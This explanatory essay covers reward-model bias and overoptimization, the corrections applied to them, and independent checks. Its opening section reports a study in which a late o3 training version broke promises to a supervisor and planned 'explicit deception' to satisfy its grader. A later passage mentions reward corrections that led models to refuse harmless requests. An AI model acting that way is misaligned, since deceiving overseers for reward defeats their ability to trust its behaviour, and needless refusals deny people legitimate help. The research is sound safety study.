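Even a perfect label for whether a model kept its word would describe only what the model did while it was being rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether honest behaviour changes with a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

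A capable model may recognize a test if the prompt states the grader's preference, so the researchers instead trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted, not how models behave, so that neither copy could just imitate behavior it had read about.

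Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or finish the task, but not both. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise. The early and late versions come from the same OpenAI o3 training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
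|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader whether the grader favored honesty or deception. It kept its promise 91% of the time when leadership supposedly wanted the task done at any cost, so deference to its developer can't explain its honesty. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the model considered what the grader would mark as a pass, described its plan as "explicit deception", and carried it out.

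The late version of the model already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so this behavior can't be attributed to the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion changed the rate little, while learning that it rewarded honesty lowered it to 9%. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

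An evaluator who saw only the copy in the last column would probably call it honest, and would be right about most of its individual promises. But a developer usually wants a policy that will stay honest elsewhere, and a record of kept promises can't distinguish that policy from one that keeps promises because it expects the grader to reward doing so. During training on an honesty reward, both policies would behave alike and score the same. MASK avoids names such as "John Doe" so that its prompts don't look like tests. This helps, but a model can hold beliefs about graders in realistic settings too.

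Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, where a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. They also measured neutral choices of code style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one, whichever party the grader opposed, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some evaluations. They concluded that the rise was not explained by later versions having absorbed the documents better, or by several other explanations they checked. They could not exclude every difference between the sets of documents, and the results describe intermediate versions of o3, not the released model.

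Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the dependence. The average shift toward the grader's preferred code style was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The same comparison on Kimi K2.5, another open model, gave 2 and 15 points. The choice was between two harmless ways of writing a loop, so these figures don't show that the cheating models had also become more likely to lie.

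## Correcting a biased reward without moving the bias elsewhere

When an audit finds that a toxicity score penalizes African American English, or that a helpfulness reward favors longer responses, the developer has four options. The developer can have raters relabel the texts with better instructions, balance the training data with counterfactual pairs (matched texts with the same label), or try a training method that discourages the classifier from using the feature. The developer can also keep the model as it is and subtract the feature's estimated contribution from every score.

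Relabelling assumes that the old labels were wrong and that better-informed raters would get them right. That is plausible for the AAE tweets but not for Jigsaw's early classifier, whose bias came from the choice of texts.

Counterfactual pairs assume that both versions deserve the same label. This is reasonable for dialect but less so for identity terms, because replacing a minority group's name with a majority group's can change what a sentence means. Balancing the data on a feature can also remove something useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which balancing preferred and rejected replies by length cut a reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Either length had carried real information about quality, or the model had learned little else. (Another group measured a drop of only 3.2 points for the same method and dataset.)

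A new training method assumes that the classifier can work without the feature. Subtraction assumes that the feature is irrelevant to quality and that it raises the scores of the policy's texts by the same amount as it raised those of the audited texts.

### How far debiasing worked for toxicity classifiers

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of training method on 86,000 tweets. The first kind trains two models together. A simple model receives only the suspect features, such as counts of listed words or the estimated dialect, and learns what they can predict. The full model learns the rest, and the researchers then discard the simple one. The second kind needs no list of features and trains on only part of the data, for instance the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, because shortcuts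 work best on easy examples.

The table shows how often the resulting classifiers flagged harmless tweets. The last column gives the share of tweets flagged for African American authors minus the share for white authors, measured on 12,000 other tweets whose authors had stated their race.

| Training | Harmless tweets naming a minority group | Harmless AAE tweets | Gap by author's race (points) |
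|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Two models, listed words | 11.2% | | |
| Two models, dialect | | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Random third of the data | 9.3% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| Hardest third of the data | 6.3% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Some AAE tweets relabelled | | 12.7% | 3.7 |

The method aimed at listed words reduced false alarms on harmless swearing from 65% to 45%, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, and the method did not help with identity terms. Training on the hardest third of the data helped with identity terms and African American English (AAE), but it barely changed the gap by race.

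The bias measured in the data poorly predicted the bias in the classifier. Identity terms correlated more strongly with toxic labels in the easiest third of the tweets than in the full set (0.077 against 0.045), but the classifier trained on that third had the lowest false alarm rate for those terms, at 5.9%.

For the last row, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. They changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier found the rewritten version harmless. This affected 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. Zhou and colleagues concluded that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. The gap by race supports this, although relabelling beat training on the hardest third of the data by only one point on AAE tweets. They also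 warned against using their procedure in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE, and recommended recruiting AAE speakers as raters.

Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, found that the success of simple methods depended heavily on how the dataset was collected. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) cites a dataset in which narrow sampling made "football" and "commentator", words nobody would have listed as suspect, among those most closely tied to the hateful label.

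In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) still found the bias in two widely used tools, Perspective API and Detoxify.

Some newer corrections for reward models have larger reported gains. One method described by Lamparth and colleagues adds training pairs in which a reply written for a different prompt is always ranked lower, so that the reward model learns to ignore qualities unrelated to the question. The policy's win rate on a length-adjusted benchmark rose from 33% to 52%, and its replies became shorter.

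A 2026 method that reweighted preference pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy on one set of easy safety items by 44 percentage points. The method's developers traced the drop to pairs in which a long, compliant answer had beaten a short refusal. The reweighting had given these pairs less influence, and the reward model now leaned toward refusing harmless requests.

### Subtracting one feature

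Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure reward bias substitution: removing one bias from a reward shifts the optimization pressure onto another, correlated one. To define it, they first write the proxy reward R̃ as a weighted sum of listed features plus a remainder:

R̃ = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder

Each φ is a feature of the reply, such as its length. The weights g are the regression coefficients described earlier, estimated on the audit distribution, and g_i is the reward's linear reliance on feature i. The standard correction subtracts that feature's term:

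M_i(R̃) = R̃ − g_i·φ_i

Fitting the corrected reward on the same texts gives a weight of zero for feature i and leaves the other weights unchanged. A developer who checks the correction on those texts will therefore always find that it worked.

Subtracting a term also changes the spread of the rewards, which affects the policy like a change in β. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

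### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing the optimal policy under the original reward with the optimal policy under the corrected one. They look at changes in true reward, the quality the developer wants, and in the other spurious features. Spurious features have no effect on true reward once the remaining features are fixed.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
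|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition of substitution counts a change in the second bias in either direction, so it is broader than the name suggests. In the construction used for the main proof, the correction reduces the second bias, yet one of the cases still counts as substitution. A developer should worry about the cases where the second bias grows.

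An invented example shows how that happens with two correlated features, length and confidence. Each reply is long or short, confident or hedged, and right or wrong. The reward model adds 0.1 to a reply's score if it is long, 0.1 if it is confident and 0.1 if it is right, but only being right matters. The audit set contains all eight kinds of reply in equal numbers, so the regression recovers the three weights exactly, and the developer subtracts the 0.1 for length.

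The developer then uses both rewards, with β set to 0.1, on five starting models. Each model writes long replies half the time, confident replies half the time and right answers half the time. The models differ only in which of these properties tend to occur together. In models where long replies tend to be hedged, 20% of long replies are confident, compared with 80% of short ones. In models where long replies tend to be right, 60% of long replies are right, compared with 40% of short ones. In models where long replies tend to be wrong, 40% of long replies are right, compared with 60% of short ones.

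| Long replies in the starting model tend to be | Right answers, original → corrected reward | Confident replies, original → corrected reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 69% → 73% | 73% → 73% | Success |
| Wrong and hedged | 71% → 75% | 63% → 75% | Contaminated success |
| Right and hedged | 75% → 71% | 58% → 71% | Harmful substitution |
| Right | 77% → 73% | 73% → 73% | Overcorrection |
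| None of these | 73% → 73% | 73% → 73% | No effect |

The correction reduces the share of long replies by 22 to 24 percentage points in every row. Confidence rises in two rows because the reward for length had been lowering it by favoring long replies, which were mostly hedged.

### Why the audit cannot tell them apart

The audit is identical in all five rows, with the same texts, original scores, corrected scores and, if the auditor has one, list of right answers. Any statistic calculated from this material therefore has the same value in every row, but the outcomes differ. Lamparth and colleagues prove the general result by constructing four starting models that share an audit distribution, a reward and a correction, yet end in success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Adding more texts or features to the audit doesn't help, because it would still lack information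 about how features occur together in the starting model's replies, and training reweights those replies.

An exception is when the audited texts are samples from the starting model and β is known, because the developer can then weight each text by exp(R̃/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would write. The estimate is unreliable if training favours replies that the starting model almost never produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

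Lamparth and colleagues also prove that replies from both optimized policies are enough to determine the outcome, if the developer measures the average true reward and the average of every tracked spurious feature for each policy. This result is true almost by definition, because these averages define the outcomes. In practice, true reward is hard to measure because the developer needs an independent measure of it. The developer can select the best of n replies as a substitute for full training.

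### A length penalty in training

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for 600 steps with GRPO. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds, then tested the trained policies on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and asked them to state a probability with each answer.

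| | Reply length (tokens) | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| No penalty | 204 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Penalty of 4 | 188 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Penalty of 8 | 170 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty shortened replies as intended, but the policy gave more wrong answers and stated them with slightly more confidence. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have seen no problem. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused these changes.

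The proposed explanation is that reward models tend to favour confident replies, while a length penalty discourages hedging because it takes extra words. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of the increase came from a drop in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, or whether the penalized policies refused more questions. They found no significant change in sycophancy.

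The penalty was a fixed number, not an estimate of how much the reward model relied on length. Training without a penalty lengthened the average reply by only 12 tokens, while training with a penalty of 8 left it 22 tokens shorter than before training. The result is therefore better evidence about penalizing length heavily than about a correction matched to the bias. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at that penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

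Problems other than overconfidence can also appear after a correction. When another group re-examined a length penalty with different models, the policy still deteriorated late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. The group gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. They used each model to pick the best of 64 replies to a prompt, once with its original scores and once with corrected ones. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The other, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations.

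On general instructions, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models went from scoring longer replies higher to scoring shorter ones higher. Only the correlation within prompts affects which replies selection or training favours. The pooled correlation is also affected by differences between prompts, since some attract both longer replies and higher scores.

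A judge that adjusts for length rated the replies chosen after the curve correction higher than the original choices for two of five reward models and lower for two others, with no clear difference for the fifth. Each difference was under two percentage points. On school mathematics, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

The activation method did better. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models, and the judge preferred its choices for four of them. For the fifth, it won only 46.2% of comparisons. Three of the researchers had helped develop the activation method, so the comparison was not entirely neutral. They also used a single setting for the curve, although the method's inventors had found that a stronger one worked better on a benchmark. Nobody measured confidence or other features in the chosen replies,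 so the wins could be clean or contaminated by a bias toward those features.

None of 30 published works on correcting preference training provided the evidence needed to certify success, and none measured confidence in the trained policy. Five showed true reward falling in some setting, two of them only in this re-test. Twelve reported an improvement in the policy but did not measure enough of the other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's replies. The missing evidence does not mean that the corrections failed. Most of the works appeared before anyone had set out this standard, and some of their gains are large.

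### Is a partial correction worth having?

An imperfect correction is often better than none. A contaminated success still improves the quality the developer wants, and the relabelled toxicity classifier was worth having even though it still flagged African American authors more often. The proof shows only that an audit can't identify the good corrections, which is no reason to leave a known bias uncorrected.

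A weaker correction may also work where the full one does harm. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction c of the feature's term and trying several values between 0 and 1. If some value raises true reward above its uncorrected level, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and the developer should look for a correction that keeps that information. In the penalty experiment, the setting of 4 produced nearly half of the shortening, and the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. But finding a good value of c requires measurements on optimized policies, which the developer may have hoped to avoid.

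Even with those measurements, the guarantee covers only the features on the list. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy could miss that the policy's formatting or refusals have become worse. The outcomes are also averages, so a policy that grew overconfident about medicine and more hesitant about history could show no change in confidence. The evidence that substitution occurs in training comes mainly from one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it can't show how common the problem is in larger systems.

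The developer also has to compare the harm each bias does. A reader can skip padding, but can't easily tell when a short, confident answer is wrong. A correction that makes answers somewhat shorter but slightly more overconfident can therefore do more harm than good, even if the two changes look equal in size.

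## Trial optimization, independent measures and the decision to train

An audit of fixed texts can't show whether a reward will improve a policy, so the developer first has to optimize against the score on a small scale and evaluate the results with a different measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting models of different lineages. They also recommend plotting at least length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which bias the developer set out to correct.

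These features can be linked in ways that nobody would guess. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length might therefore favour flattery. (When the models gave separate yes-or-no verdicts, the link with length was too weak to distinguish from chance.)

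### Best-of-n at rising n

The developer samples 64 replies to each test prompt, scores them all, and picks the highest-scoring reply from each of three sets: the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. The developer then applies the independent measure to the selected replies and counts their untargeted features.

If the second measure is automatic, the developer can use it to rate every reply and average over all possible subsets of n replies instead of using one. In a pool of N replies ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the reply at rank i has the highest score in a random subset of n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), because the other n − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 replies below it. Averaging makes the curve much less noisy.

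The KL divergence from the starting model has a simple upper bound. Let u be the share of the model's replies that the winner outscores. If no two replies tie, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its divergence from a uniform distribution is

ln n − (n−1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Repeated replies make the true divergence smaller. If a model always writes the same reply, the divergence is zero for any n.

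Best-of-n sampling can make a reply at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model. If a fault occurs once in a million replies, best-of-64 will raise that to at most 64 in a million, whereas reinforcement learning with a light KL penalty can make the fault appear in most replies. The trial therefore also needs a short training run, because best-of-n is good at exposing common faults but not rare ones.

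### Overoptimization curves

The standard picture of what happens as optimization increases comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more measurements than people could supply, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

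The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how quickly that rate falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000.

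The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25. It assumes that the proxy score rises with d.

| n | Bound on KL | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at an n of about 150, so a trial that ended at n = 64 would not show it falling. The trial would still show the two curves separating, because between n = 16 and n = 64 the proxy gains 0.43 and the gold score only 0.09. A developer who waits for the independent measure to fall before worrying will often wait too long.

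Independent, bell-shaped noise in the proxy can't produce the fall by itself. If the proxy equals the gold score plus such noise, the gold score rises by a fixed fraction of a point for each extra point of proxy score. That fraction is the proxy's reliability in classical test theory. With a reliability of 0.8, the gold score would keep rising by 0.8 points per proxy point, however hard one optimized. A fall means either that the noise takes unusually extreme values or, as Gao and colleagues think more likely, that the proxy learned a relation that fails on the optimized replies. Their example is a proxy that learned to favour long answers because longer answers were better in its training data.

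Some of Gao and colleagues' other results help in planning a trial. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence, which suggests that a small policy can show where a larger one will peak, although they compared only two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so 3.17 is not a target that carries over from one method to the other. The methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, so proxy score is the better horizontal axis for the plot. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

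The study's main limitation is that the gold model replaces the raters. The curves therefore show how far the proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from the construct. If the gold model scored flattering answers higher, a policy could become more flattering while its gold score kept rising.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization. It measured the outcome by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's replies. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

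Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but not by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a rule. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes that the quality of replies follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so the data can't identify a reply better than the best of 2M draws. The expected quality of the best draw grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Past a divergence of about log M, the labels provide no more information for further optimization.

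Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely. If the rule holds, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40%, and doubling the 300,000 adds less than 3%. Buying more labels of the same kind is therefore a poor remedy for a developer whose trial has gone badly. For the smallest proxy, the results were consistent with both this rule and plain log M. The gold standard was again a reward model, and they have yet to test the rule on human preferences or on a trained policy.

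### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Choosing the reward model with the best benchmark score would be simpler than running the trial, and two groups have checked whether it works.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used each of nine popular reward models to choose preferred and rejected replies to the same 8,000 prompts. They used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's choices, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, the best copy scored 1216 and the untrained model 1178, which means the copy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untrained model, though by less than the margin of error. The lowest-scoring copy was trained on the choices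 of the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

Scores on RewardBench, then the main public benchmark, correlated negatively with these results. Accuracy on individual human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts also predicted the results better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

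The correlation of 0.77 is less certain than it may appear. With nine reward models, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues had compared many measures before singling out this one. The benchmark's preferences also came from Chatbot Arena, so the predictor and the outcome shared a method. If visitors to the site liked confident, nicely formatted answers, that preference would affect both the benchmark scores and the outcome.

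Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same starting policy in separate reinforcement learning runs. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to about 68 led to much the same results.

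The exceptions were reward models built on a different line of models from the policy. Several of these had top benchmark scores but improved the policy little or not at all. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the policy's also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reproduce a good reward model's training recipe in their own set-up rather than download the finished model.

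Developers can therefore use benchmark accuracy to rule out bad rewards, but not to choose among decent ones. Best-of-n results are also limited evidence, since rewards that did well in selection failed in training. The short trial run has to use the policy the developer intends to train. The second starting model is a test of whether a good result depends on the pairing of reward and starting model.

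### What makes a second measure independent

This problem arose in schools long before it arose in language models. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large American school district that pressured schools to raise test scores. When the district replaced its standard test with a competing one, third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower on it than on the new test, which their teachers now prepared them for.

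The first drop alone might have meant that the new test was harder. The second drop rules this out, because by then scores were lower on the old test. Pupils did better on whichever test their schools had been preparing for. Both tests were meant to measure third-grade mathematics, so a good part of the recovery in scores came from skill at one particular test.

The old test worked as a check because it covered the same subject with different questions and nobody was teaching to it any longer. A second measure for a reward must likewise aim at the same construct, have played no part in training, and have different weaknesses.

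In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looked much less like the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. An evaluation built from the same kind of cases as the training data would not have shown the difference between the two methods. Holding back 10% of the training prompts does not give a developer an independent measure, because the held-back prompts come from the same source and the same scorer marks them.

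Measures can share weaknesses without sharing any data. Gehrmann asked language models to judge whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, although human raters agree only 73% of the time on this task. A smaller, older model trained specifically on such judgments matched human raters better than either. If one of the two reasoning models had supplied a reward and the other had checked the result, their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Gehrmann also notes that developers often use evaluation metrics to produce the training data for reward models. Any record of how a reward's labels were produced should therefore cover the second measure too, in case one was derived from the other.

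The correlation between the reward and the second measure before optimization gives an estimate of how much the second measure should rise. Suppose the reward and a panel's ratings correlate 0.6 among the starting model's replies to the same prompt. If the relation is linear, a rise of one standard deviation in reward should bring a rise of 0.6 standard deviations in the ratings. Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation and the expected rise in the same proportion, so the comparison stays fair. If the reward has risen by 2 standard deviations and the ratings by 0.3 instead of 1.2, the relation that justified the reward no longer holds, even though both measures have risen.

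A measure also becomes less independent as developers use it to choose between policies. A developer who trains ten policies and keeps the one that the panel likes best has run best-of-10 on the panel. Setting aside some prompts and raters for one final check helps.

### Separate detectors in toxicity training

Hu and colleagues evaluated English text with a Danish classifier that had no part in the training. This made the classifier independent, but not necessarily able to tell toxic English replies from harmless ones. Someone should have checked that before using it, and a hundred labelled examples would have been enough.

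*Let the Models Respond* (2023) used a better pairing of reward and outcome measure. It used a hate speech detector for the reward and measured the outcome with Perspective API, which scores English toxicity and was trained on different data. Both may still be biased by identity terms and African American English (AAE), so agreement between them would not show that the reward is free of those biases.

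Training can also change how well other detectors work. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer toxic comments less toxically. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and they used a detector to pick the least and most toxic of the five as a preference pair. The detector was either a text classifier or one or more probes that read the model's internal activations. They then tested probes that had not been used in training, some fitted before it and others fitted afterwards to the trained model.

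| Detector that chose the pairs | Toxic replies (23% before training) | Accuracy of older held-out probes | Accuracy of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Accuracy here is the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. Probes were least accurate after training on the text classifier, although training on probes might have been expected to teach the model to evade them. Fitting new probes did not help. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores favors keeping the features that the probes use.

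Another possible explanation is that training against the text classifier left a larger share of false alarms among the replies it still flagged, as happened in DeepMind's detoxification study. The classifier's labels determined which replies counted as toxic throughout, including in the final test, so a sound probe would then match them less often and look less accurate. The 11% also comes from this classifier, so it is not an independent measure of the policy trained against it.

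The study used one small model and one random seed, and it measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by only three replies. This is too little evidence to show which kind of detector makes the safer reward, but it is good reason to re-test every detector after training, using replies newly labelled by people.

### An invented case

An American city wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing and benefits. Residents are often angry, and the starting model sometimes answers them with contempt. The developer has an open toxicity classifier and five options: maximize its score, cap the reward at a threshold, use it to filter replies, use it only to monitor them, or reject it. All the figures are invented.

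The developer first writes down the construct. A reply is demeaning if it insults the resident or a group, or treats them as stupid, dishonest or undeserving. Naming a group, quoting the resident's own words and bluntly refusing a request don't count. People who have used the service judge borderline cases, and some of them speak AAE.

The labels come from crowdworkers who rated single comments from news sites without seeing the conversation, and nobody recorded what varieties of English the workers spoke. Both are weaknesses, but the classifier's weights are public, so no update can change the reward during training.

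The next test uses 300 matched pairs. A typical harmless reply has log-odds of toxicity of −5, a probability of under 1%. Adding an insult raises the log-odds by 6, naming a group by 0.9, quoting a resident's AAE by 0.7, and adding polite contempt by 0.3. The classifier responds strongly to insults but hardly at all to polite contempt, which is also part of the construct. It responds slightly to group names and quoted AAE, which are not part of it.

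If the reward is the negated log-odds and β is 0.5, the 0.9-point penalty for naming a group will multiply the odds of doing so by exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. That is a serious loss for a service whose residents ask about disability benefits and refugee housing. The developer therefore tries a second version, which stops rewarding improvement once the log-odds fall to −2, a probability of about 12%, because the classifier's differences below that level mean little. Under this cap, a harmless reply earns 2 points whether or not it names a group. The cap preserves the meaningful difference between harmless replies and insults. A typical insult, at +1, earns −1, and the 3 points it loses multiply its odds by exp(−6), or about 0.0025.

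The trial uses two starting models, A and B. A panel of residents judges 2,000 of each version's replies to hostile messages. The developer also counts how often each version names a group in response to 400 prompts that invite it to do so, and how often it refuses 400 ordinary questions.

| Version | Flagged by the classifier | Demeaning, according to the panel | Names a group when invited | Refuses ordinary questions |
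|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 61% | 3% |
| A, best of 4 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 54% | 3% |
| A, best of 16 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 45% | 4% |
| A, best of 64 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 38% | 5% |
| A, short run | 0.0% | 0.6% | 24% | 9% |
| A, short run with cap | 0.1% | 0.7% | 60% | 3% |
| B, untrained | 1.2% | 1.5% | 55% | 2% |
| B, short run | 0.0% | 0.5% | 20% | 4% |
| B, short run with cap | 0.1% | 0.6% | 54% | 2% |

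Maximizing the score greatly reduces the number of demeaning replies the panel finds. But nearly all of that reduction occurs by n = 16, and after that the policy mostly stops naming groups. With the cap, the panel's figures are almost as low. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the panel's ratings can't distinguish 0.6% from 0.7%. The other two columns hardly change.

The developer chooses the cap, though filtering would also have been reasonable. If the system discards the 2% of replies above the threshold and tries again, no other kind of reply can become more than about 2% more common, including replies with faults the classifier misses. But this chatbot shows each reply on screen as the model writes it, and a filter would have to hold the reply back until it was complete. Monitoring alone would leave the contempt in place. Rejecting the classifier would have been right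 if the panel's figures had stayed level while the flags disappeared.

### The decision as a validity argument

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that testers set out the chain of inferences from a test taker's performance to a decision, then look for the weakest one. The chain usually has four inferences: from performance to score, from score to performance on similar tasks, from performance on those tasks to the construct in real life, and from the construct to a decision. More ambitious uses need more evidence. The city's chain looks like this.

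| Inference | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Replies above the threshold are mostly insults | The matched pairs | People find that most flagged replies are quotations or AAE |
| Generalization | This holds for what the chatbot will write | Two starting models, 2,000 hostile messages | Residents write in ways the test messages did not cover |
| Extrapolation | Fewer replies above the threshold means less contempt | The panel's figures fell for both models | The panel's figures rise while flags stay near zero |
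| Decision | Training with the cap does more good than harm | Naming of groups and refusals held steady | Either one gets worse |

Extrapolation is the weakest step in the argument. The classifier misses polite contempt, which probably makes up most of the 0.7% that remains, and a longer run could train the policy to produce more of it. The argument also doesn't support maximizing the same score. That would require score differences far below the threshold to reflect differences in contempt, which the matched pairs contradict.

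The last column of the table becomes a set of conditions for stopping. The developer ends the full run if:

- the panel finds more than 1.2% of 2,000 replies demeaning at any check;
- the policy names a group on fewer than 54% of the prompts that invite it;
- it refuses more than 6% of ordinary questions;
- its divergence from the starting model passes the largest value in the trial, since nobody has seen what the policy writes beyond that point.

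The first three limits are each at least two standard errors from the trial's result, so chance alone will seldom stop the run. None of them uses the reward, which will be high whatever happens. If the classifier, the starting model or the chatbot's intended users change, the argument no longer applies, and the developer has to redo the parts affected.

### What the checks cost

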